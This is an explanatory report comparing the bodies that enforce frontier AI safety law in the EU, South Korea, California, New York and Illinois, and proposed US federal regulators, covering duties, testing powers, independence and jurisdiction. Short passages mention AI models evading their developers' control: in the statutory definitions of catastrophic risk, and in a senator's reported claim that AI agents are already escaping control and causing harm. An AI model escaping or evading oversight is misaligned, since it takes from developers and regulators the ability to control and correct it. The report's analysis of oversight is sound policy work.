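# Who enforces safety rules for frontier AI: the EU AI Office, national authorities, South Korea's science ministry and US state agencies

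## The laws, the duties and the bodies that enforce them

Frontier AI regulation places safety duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The largest developers first took on such duties voluntarily by publishing safety frameworks, which describe how they would look for severe dangers in their models and contain them. The European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have since made some version of this compulsory, although the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect as of December 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, so the US rules could change.

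The laws differ more in who enforces them than in what they require of developers. Part of the European Commission enforces the rules in the EU, and the science ministry does so in South Korea. In the United States, enforcement is split among emergency-management agencies, a financial regulator and state attorneys general.

### Frontier models and their developers

The EU assigns AI models and AI systems to different authorities. A model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists largely of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A system is what people use, such as a chatbot or a tool for ranking job applicants, and many systems can run on one model.

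The American statutes define a "foundation model" as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (elementary arithmetic steps such as multiplications). According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The threshold uses computation as a proxy for capability. A developer can estimate its computing needs before training but learns what the model can do only afterwards.

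The EU's equivalent category is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, is presumed to be in that category. The EU threshold is also more flexible than the American one. The Commission can designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts, and it can change the threshold through secondary legislation. In California, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. In SB 53's findings, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier,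 may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require a further law.

The American statutes also sort companies by size. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties and the main penalties fall on this second group. In all three states, a smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents to the government, but the civil-penalty clauses name only large frontier developers.

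### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

SB 53 puts numbers on catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
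- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acting in a way that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. It excludes risks from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

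The definition of systemic risk that accompanies the EU AI Act's *Article 55* has no casualty figure. It covers risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale from a model into the products that depend on it. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document providers can follow to demonstrate compliance, narrows this by naming four risks that they must always assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

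The EU definition overlaps a good deal with California's, but the state laws have no direct counterpart to its coverage of manipulation. They also have none for harm that accumulates over many small incidents, because they count casualties and damage one incident at a time. EU enforcers therefore have a wider range of risks to understand than those in California or New York, and there is more room to argue about whether a given danger falls within the definition.

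### Horizontal laws and frontier-only statutes

The EU AI Act is a horizontal law, meaning that it covers AI across many uses and harms, with frontier duties as one part. It bans some practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in sensitive fields, obliges companies to disclose certain AI-generated content, and has a chapter on general-purpose models. These parts take effect at different times. A 2026 amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor.

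South Korea's AI Basic Act is equally broad. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides it into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and wider governance duties for high-impact systems. CSET's translation, published under the law's formal title, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes the assessment of schoolchildren among the high-impact fields. The Act is also meant to promote the AI industry.

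Frontier-only statutes apply only to developers of the most capable models. California enacted the first in the United States when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated on purpose, with California contributing transparency requirements, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits.

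None of these laws has yet produced a fully specialist enforcer for frontier AI. The state statutes cover a narrow subject and a small number of companies, but they are enforced by agencies whose main work is something else. Enforcers of the horizontal laws are responsible for AI as a whole, and catastrophic risk is a small and technically unusual part of that work. The closest to specialists are the AI Office's unit for models with systemic risk and the office that New York is to have within its financial regulator.

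### What each law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and provide it on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Providers who follow neither the Code of Practice nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission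 that they comply by adequate alternative means. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act contains the duties for frontier AI. As Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* summarises them, an operator must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI lifecycle, set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The article applies only to systems that exceed 10^26 operations of computation, use state-of-the-art technology and carry risks that could broadly affect fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Few models are likely to meet all three conditions. The law took effect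 on 22 January 2026, but the science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year in which it would mostly hold back from investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life.

**California's SB 53** requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models it uses only internally. The state sets no thresholds of its own, so a developer is bound largely by its own framework, and failing to comply with it is a violation. Each new frontier model needs a transparency report, which for large developers includes summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers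 must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, a short statutory list of events such as a loss of control that causes injury. The statute protects employees who work on these risks and disclose dangers or violations. It has applied since 1 January 2026, as UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* confirms.

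**New York's RAISE Act.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Descriptions from before the amendment are now misleading. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the earlier bill's ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and no longer identifies large developers by their spending on computation. It repeats most of SB 53's duties almost word for word, but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports. New York's main additions are that large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement identifying their owners and contacts and pay a share of the enforcer's costs, and that the new office can write rules, including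 further reporting requirements. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

**Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.** Governor JB Pritzker signed this law on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and most of its duties match California's, and its disclosure statement and cost-sharing are much like New York's. Unlike those states' laws, it requires an annual audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as going significantly further than the other two states. California's SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53, also included an audit requirement, but SB 53 dropped it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have access to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and report on whether the developer has substantially complied.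 Disclosure statements begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028.

### The bodies

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. It has no legal personality of its own, and references to it in the AI Act mean the Commission, which is why the Commission appears as the body that imposes fines. In the member states, national market-surveillance authorities check AI systems against the Act. In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) enforces the law. Reports under California's law go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and New York's will go to an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS). Illinois chose its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS).

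| Law | In force | Receives information | Can test models | Can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | AI Office; national authorities for some material | AI Office, directly or through outside experts | European Commission |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026, with most investigations and fines deferred for at least a year | MSIT | MSIT has a general power to investigate facts | MSIT |
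| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Cal OES; attorney general for employee reports | No state body under the statute | Attorney general, by civil action |
| New York's RAISE Act | **Not yet in force**; starts 1 January 2027 | DFS office | No state body under the statute | Attorney general, by civil action; DFS office for disclosure-statement failures |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | **Not yet in force**; starts 1 January 2027, framework and audits 1 January 2028 | IEMA-OHS and attorney general | No state body under the statute; private auditors check compliance | Attorney general, by civil action; IEMA-OHS for disclosure-statement failures |

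The column on testing shows the sharpest difference. The AI Office usually begins with documents. It can send a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers that the Commission can back with fines. If the response is not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows it to evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code.

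None of the three state statutes gives a public body an equivalent power. Cal OES reviews the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no means to run experiments on the model involved. The Illinois audit checks compliance, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its framework without establishing whether the framework's tests were any good. The required expertise in frontier-model safety should still make an obviously weak test harder to miss.

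According to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, South Korea's science minister can investigate the facts, order a company to suspend or correct a violation, and fine it for disobeying. The ministry therefore handles reporting, investigation and punishment, as the EU AI Office does. But the power to investigate facts may not include the power to examine a model, and the ministry has had little occasion to test this because of the grace period.

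### Technical capacity and independence

Two measures help in comparing these bodies. The first is technical capacity, meaning the expert staff, access to models, tools and budget an enforcer needs to judge a developer's safety claims for itself. Expert staff are people who could design a test of whether a model helps with weapons development, or notice that a company's own test was too easy. Tools include test suites and the computing power to run them.

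Someone using a model through its ordinary interface sees only its outputs, while someone with the weights can modify the model and study what happens inside it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, provides the strongest formal access in any of these regimes. The Commission may ask for the weights, the infrastructure hosting the model and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

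The AI Office needs staff and outside evaluators to use its legal access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit overseeing systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Measured against that figure, the AI Office was short of staff in May 2026, although its legal powers were strong.

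Independence is an enforcer's freedom, in law and in practice, from direction by politicians and by the firms it supervises. It has four parts:

- *Appointment and dismissal.* Who chooses the head of the body, and on what grounds can they remove that person?
- *Funding.* An annual government budget can shrink after an unpopular case. New York and Illinois will instead charge large frontier developers for the cost of administration. The state calculates each company's share, which limits the leverage that paying the bill might otherwise bring.
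- *Mandate.* An agency may have other goals that compete with safety. MSIT promotes the AI industry as well as enforcing the Act, and the International Trade Administration reports that it emphasises "minimum regulation".
- *Freedom from instruction.* Can a superior order the body to open a case or drop one? New York's office will report to the superintendent of financial services, and the AI Office sits within the Commission's own hierarchy.

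Questions about independence also apply to outside experts who do an enforcer's technical work. When the Commission appoints an evaluator, it must consider whether the evaluator shares owners, managers or staff with AI companies, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Illinois forbids auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

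An enforcer's need for expertise can conflict with its need for independence. If few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, an enforcer that wants expertise quickly will probably have to recruit from the developers or from firms that work for them. Strict conflict-of-interest rules protect it from those companies' influence but leave it fewer people to hire.

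## Choosing the enforcer when the law is written

A legislature that regulates frontier AI must decide which public body will apply the law. It can create a specialist body, add a unit to an existing regulator, use a ministry or an emergency office, or leave the work to a prosecutor who sues after a violation. Most of the laws combine these options because enforcement involves writing detailed rules, receiving reports, examining models and bringing cases. SB 53, for example, divides the work among Cal OES, the attorney general and the Department of Technology.

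### Five kinds of enforcer

A new specialist body has a single subject, so its leaders cannot set frontier AI aside for more familiar work. The law that creates it can also set pay and hiring rules that suit people who might otherwise work for an AI company. The main drawback is delay, because the body has to hire staff and develop procedures and precedents from scratch while the models it supervises keep improving. It would also oversee very few companies and depend on them for most of its information. A later legislature could deeply cut such a small agency's funding without annoying many voters.

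Short deadlines make it harder for a new enforcer to get started. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would create a federal office for frontier AI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, lists the office's duties: to review the law's thresholds, set up confidential channels for incident and risk reports, read the reports, license private verification organisations, collect fees from large developers, and advise the commerce secretary on emergency orders to suspend a model. The regulations and reporting channels would be due within 180 days of passage. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, allowed more than two years for the first regulations.

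A unit inside an existing regulator starts with lawyers, investigators and experience supervising reluctant companies. Since 2017, New York's DFS has required banks and insurers to run cybersecurity programmes and report certain incidents within 72 hours, so it knows how to handle sensitive reports from large companies. But financial supervision is little help in judging whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen, and a bank failure would draw the superintendent's attention away from AI.

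A ministry has a large budget, a seat in cabinet and often its own research institutes. South Korea's AI Safety Institute, for example, belongs to a government-funded research institute under MSIT, so the ministry can use its technical staff. But ministers also have other goals, including the growth of the industry they regulate.

Emergency offices run around the clock and already work with police, hospitals and utilities, which would matter if a model had helped someone release a pathogen. But their staff mostly deal with fires, floods and earthquakes, and have little experience investigating companies. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that developers must report imminent dangers to law enforcement or a similar authority first because such authorities can respond swiftly in ways that Cal OES, the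 state's emergency office, may not.

A legislature that assigns enforcement to the attorney general does not have to create a new agency. The office already has trial lawyers, and it can take on a powerful company because it does not need to preserve a working relationship with it. Voters elect the attorney general in California, New York and Illinois, so a governor cannot dismiss one for bringing a politically awkward case. However, a lawsuit comes after a violation, which may be too late if the harm is catastrophic. Prosecutors also have to find out that a violation has happened. Under SB 53 the question will often be whether a company followed its own framework, and the company holds much of the evidence.

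### California: from a frontier board to the emergency office

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in California in February 2024, originally placed a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. Amendments that August removed the division. According to the California Legislature's summary, the final version instead created a Board of Frontier Models. It would have belonged to the Government Operations Agency, and the Department of Technology would have had no control over it. The agency would issue regulations every year, including updates to the definition of a covered model, and the Board would have to approve them before they took effect.

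Besides making rules, the Board would have helped write safety guidance and set auditing standards, but it would not have tested models. Even under this proposal, California's most ambitious, developers would have hired private auditors to check their compliance. The attorney general would have had the power to request unredacted records and sue.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, apparently for reasons that had little to do with the Board. In the passages of his veto message quoted in the committee's September analysis, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted regulation to be based on evidence, and pointed to work under way at the federal US AI Safety Institute and in his own administration.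 A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models but omits the Board, the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing models that posed unreasonable risks, and SB 1047's heaviest penalties. This suggests that he objected more to the weight of SB 1047's obligations than to its narrow scope.

The 8 July 2025 text of SB 53, which the committee's July analysis describes, gave the attorney general nearly every role. The office would have received incident reports from developers and the public, reviewed those from developers and sued over violations. It could also have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation. The 5 September text sent incident reports to Cal OES instead. The attorney general kept the lawsuits and the reports from employees but lost the power to make rules, and the Department of Technology now had to send recommendations to the legislature.

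Committee staff listed the loss of rule-making, the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. Their September analysis does not explain the choice of Cal OES. One possible reason is that companies report more candidly to a body that does not prosecute them. In American aviation, for example, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, runs the confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration. If that was the aim, SB 53 achieves it only in part, because Cal OES may share incident reports with other state departments and companies can be sued for failing to report.

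The September changes left California without any agency that can extend the law to new developers or tighten it by regulation. Cal OES can still give companies another way to comply by designating federal laws or guidance that meet the state's standard. The state's one planned technical resource, a public computing cluster called CalCompute that would support safety research, belongs to a separate consortium and depends on the legislature for funding.

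Industry groups also had doubts about Cal OES. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the risk summaries that developers send there. Legislators had already required Cal OES to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. That restriction makes it harder for an enforcer without technical staff to get outside help in understanding them.

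### New York and Illinois

New York moved in the opposite direction from California, towards a regulator. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The amendment that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 sent them instead to a new office within DFS and gave that office the power to write rules. When she announced that she had signed the original bill in December 2025, Hochul described an office that would assess large frontier developers and publish annual reports.

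New York gained the office, a stronger administrator, through a compromise in which the legislature gave up its release ban. The office therefore has weaker rules to administer, though its power to write rules may make up for some of the loss.

Illinois legislators could see the other two states' arrangements and chose an emergency agency, IEMA-OHS, with the attorney general also receiving information. The three states share their definitions, but each chose a different kind of agency or divided the work differently. Legislators can copy another state's definitions, but they have to assign enforcement to an agency their own state already has or pay for a new one.

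### The EU and South Korea

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models and left most enforcement to national authorities. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and CSIS recounts that the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to rework the Act for generative models. That June, the European Parliament proposed an AI Office, an independent EU body with its own legal personality that would mainly coordinate national authorities. Negotiators kept the name but made the Office part of the Commission, and gave the Commission the exclusive power to supervise model providers.

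The reason given in Recital 162, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is to make the best use of expertise and synergies at EU level. A frontier model can reach all 27 member states at once, and few of them could hire people able to test it. This explains why supervision should be central, but not why the Commission should do it rather than the independent body Parliament had proposed. Using the Commission was quicker because it already had staff, premises and the legal authority to impose fines, whereas an independent agency would have needed its own governing structure.

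The Commission later created the specialist unit itself. The AI Office structure it announced in May 2024 had five units, including one for AI safety and another for regulation and compliance, neither of which the Act requires.

South Korea's choice of the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) needed less debate. MSIT already ran the government's AI policy, and the National Assembly committee that oversees it merged 19 AI bills into the AI Basic Act. Choosing another enforcer would have meant taking a growing field away from the ministry that had built it up.

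### Proposals for a US federal body

Members of Congress have proposed almost every kind of enforcer, including some that no state could provide:

- In a 2023 framework published by the Office of Richard Blumenthal, an independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and audit them, possibly sharing enforcement with state attorneys general.
- Mitt Romney and four other members of the U.S. Senate, in 2024, proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. Under the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an under secretary for AI safety would have had charge of this work.
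- Josh Hawley's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the Secretary of Energy run an evaluation programme. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models for testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports.
- A bipartisan House bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.
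- Bernie Sanders's September 2026 bill to ban superintelligence would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

The Energy Department is the strongest candidate on technical grounds, at least for weapons risks. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons and operate some of the world's largest supercomputers, and many of their staff already have security clearances. It has no comparable record of regulating software companies, so a programme there might produce excellent evaluations but struggle to turn them into orders that survive in court.

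The proposal closest to a dedicated frontier regulator came from Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim in September 2026. Their bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026), would establish an AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce. The Board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls, and developers would have to give it access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Developers would also have to adopt safety plans and report incidents to the government.

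Unlike the state agencies, a body with those powers could examine a model before its public release and assess it against a standard that the developer did not write. Whether 45 days is enough would depend on how many models the Board received at once and how many testers it had.

Warner's earlier bill, from July, had a different design. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises the bill, which would place an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Developers would give model weights to an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), at least 21 days before launch. The September plan would instead give the safety board itself access to the models. The September plan is simpler and puts the people who write the standards in contact with the models,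 but the NSA has cyber expertise that a new board would take years to match.

Schatz argued for the Board on the Senate floor by asking whether companies heading for some of the largest stock-market flotations in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Grube (2026) reports in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* that he also pointed to AI agents already escaping their developers' control and causing harm. Both arguments count against leaving the standards to the companies, but neither requires a new regulator.

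Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He argued that the bill gave the Board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and Roll Call reports that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws. His complaint about concentrated authority deserves an answer, because a board that writes the standards, inspects the models and decides who has failed can be hard to challenge. Separating the decision on penalties from the inspection would address much of that complaint and still leave a specialist body.

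Cruz was working on a rival bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Sources told Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026) that this was the only bill with a viable chance before 2027. Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency and the certification of new models. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by October 2026.

### Does the form of the law decide the enforcer?

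The drafting histories show that a legislature's choice between a horizontal law and a frontier-only statute is only loosely connected to the kind of enforcer it chooses.

| Law or bill | Form | Main bodies for frontier duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | Frontier-only | New board in the Government Operations Agency; attorney general |
| SB 53, July 2025 text | Frontier-only | Attorney general |
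| SB 53 as enacted | Frontier-only | Cal OES; attorney general |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Frontier-only | Homeland security division; attorney general |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Frontier-only | New office in DFS; attorney general |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier-only | IEMA-OHS; attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Horizontal | AI Office in the European Commission |
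| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Horizontal | MSIT |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the most useful cases because each changed enforcer during drafting while remaining a frontier-only statute, so the form of the law cannot explain the change. The two horizontal laws also led to different enforcers. The EU has a unit for the most capable models, while South Korea gave the work to a general science ministry.

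The law's form could still affect how well the enforcer does its job. Supporters of a horizontal law can point to shared resources. The AI Office belongs to the Commission department that also enforces the EU's rules for large online platforms, so it can borrow lawyers and procedures from colleagues who have already investigated some of the same companies. A frontier-only agency would have to pay for its own lawyers and procedures out of a budget that covers a handful of developers.

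A broad regulator also depends less on any one industry. If it supervises hospitals, banks and employers as well as AI developers, it can damage its relationship with one developer and still have plenty of work and sources of information. This advantage is smaller for the AI Office staff who evaluate frontier models. They deal with the same few companies that a frontier-only agency would, and some of them may hope to work at one of those companies one day.

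The first argument against horizontal laws is that more visible harms can draw the enforcer's attention away from catastrophic risk. Deepfakes, missing labels and unfair hiring tools have identifiable victims who complain to regulators and the press, but a model that might help with a weapon produces no complaints until someone uses it. An agency that sets its priorities by the complaints it receives will therefore neglect catastrophic risk, even if the law treats it as the most serious problem. MSIT is particularly likely to be distracted, because South Korea's frontier duties will probably cover few models, while a great many businesses have to label AI-generated content. The AI Office also has to encourage codes of practice on labelling, although its separate safety unit gives it some protection against this distraction.

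A horizontal law also gives more industries a reason to fight it. The frontier rules kept their timetable when the AI Omnibus reopened the EU AI Act, but they might not if it is reopened again. American bills that covered only frontier AI hardly had an easier time. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 lost its audits, and the RAISE Act lost its release ban before it took effect. With a bill this narrow, any concession to opponents has to come from the frontier duties.

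In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed both a broad AI bill and a narrow one. They first published the broad bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as a discussion draft, which Roll Call put at 269 pages. Its subjects ranged from workforce training and AI literacy to international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* says the draft would formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within the Department of Commerce. The FRONTIER Act, which covers only frontier AI, came out of the same project, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to House committees on 23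 July.

The broad draft's sunset clause, which a narrow bill could just as easily include, is a bigger problem for the enforcer than the draft's breadth. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that CAISI's establishment and most of the other major provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so the government would build institutions only to dismantle them. Three years is a short time to recruit scarce specialists, and the best candidates may not leave secure jobs for an agency that could vanish.

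The form of the law does affect the amount of routine work. A horizontal law generates enough to keep a permanent staff busy, and managers can then assign some of that staff to frontier models, as the Commission did. A state with a frontier-only statute may receive only a few incident reports a year, which makes a separate agency look extravagant and an existing one look attractive. This probably helps explain the generalist offices in California and Illinois. Legislators can still create a separate agency if they are willing to fund one that has little routine work, as California's legislature was when it passed SB 1047.

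New York's specialist frontier office is also more permanent than the AI Office's safety unit. It exists by statute, so abolishing it would take another act of the legislature, whereas the European Commission can reorganise the safety unit at will.

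## Deciding which authority has the case

When several bodies enforce the same law, each problem has to reach the right one. This is harder with frontier AI because one model can run inside thousands of products, and a danger may come from the model, a product or the way someone uses it. The EU assigns models and systems to different supervisors. In South Korea, a lead ministry works alongside older sector regulators. US states separate the agencies that receive information from the prosecutors who can sue.

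### The EU's line between models and systems

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of model providers, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator that thinks a model is dangerous cannot itself use the Act to investigate or fine the provider. Article 89 lets the Office monitor providers, including whether those that signed the Code of Practice follow it.

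National market-surveillance authorities oversee most AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections, and impose penalties. The European Data Protection Supervisor does the same job for systems that EU institutions use.

Many AI companies sell both a model and a system that runs on it, so a strict division between model and system supervision would have given them two supervisors for what customers see as one product. The original Article 75, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office powers to "monitor and supervise" a system when the same provider had developed both the system and its model. Those powers were not exclusive, so a national authority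 could still open its own case against the same system.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amending law that also delayed the high-risk rules, settled this in the AI Office's favour. Parliament adopted it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Office has been the only supervisor of two groups of systems:

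- systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider, or by another company in the same corporate group;
- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The reference to corporate groups prevents a company from avoiding the rule by training its model in one subsidiary and running the chatbot from another. The platform rule applies regardless of who made the model, so it also covers a social network's assistant that runs on an unrelated developer's model.

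Under several exceptions, national authorities rather than the AI Office supervise some of a model provider's own systems. The exceptions cover AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices; safety components of critical infrastructure; certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions; and systems used in the administration of justice. The regulation's preamble justifies these exceptions on the grounds that each sector has specialist supervisors. The infrastructure exception is the awkward one for catastrophic risk. If an AI company sold its own safety software for an electricity grid, a national authority would supervise that software, while the AI Office would still supervise the company's chatbot.

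The AI Office's new authority covers the companies that provide these systems. National authorities still supervise a business that uses a chatbot at work (a "deployer" in the Act), unless it belongs to the provider's group. Providers of high-risk systems under the Office's supervision report serious incidents to it. The Office is also responsible for any outside assessment that such a system needs before sale, and it must warn a country's national authority before restricting a system there.

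Christoph warned before the law passed that these extra responsibilities would worsen the AI Office's shortage of resources. The final text requires "adequate resources" for the Office but makes this subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any staff posts.

### How a case reaches the AI Office

National authorities, companies and outside experts can all ask the AI Office to act, although the Office decides what to do.

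| Provision | Who can use it | What it concerns | What the AI Office must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 75(2a), added in 2026 | National market-surveillance authority | A system that only the AI Office supervises | State within four months whether it will act, with reasons if not |
| Article 75(3) | National authority investigating a high-risk system | Missing information about the model underneath | Obtain and supply relevant information |
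| Article 88(2) | National market-surveillance authority | A model provider | Consider using its powers; the article sets no deadline |
| Article 89(2) | Company that builds a system on the model | An alleged breach by the model provider | Examine the complaint; the article sets no deadline |
| Article 90 | Scientific Panel | A dangerous model, or one that belongs in the systemic-risk category | Decide within two weeks whether to use its powers |

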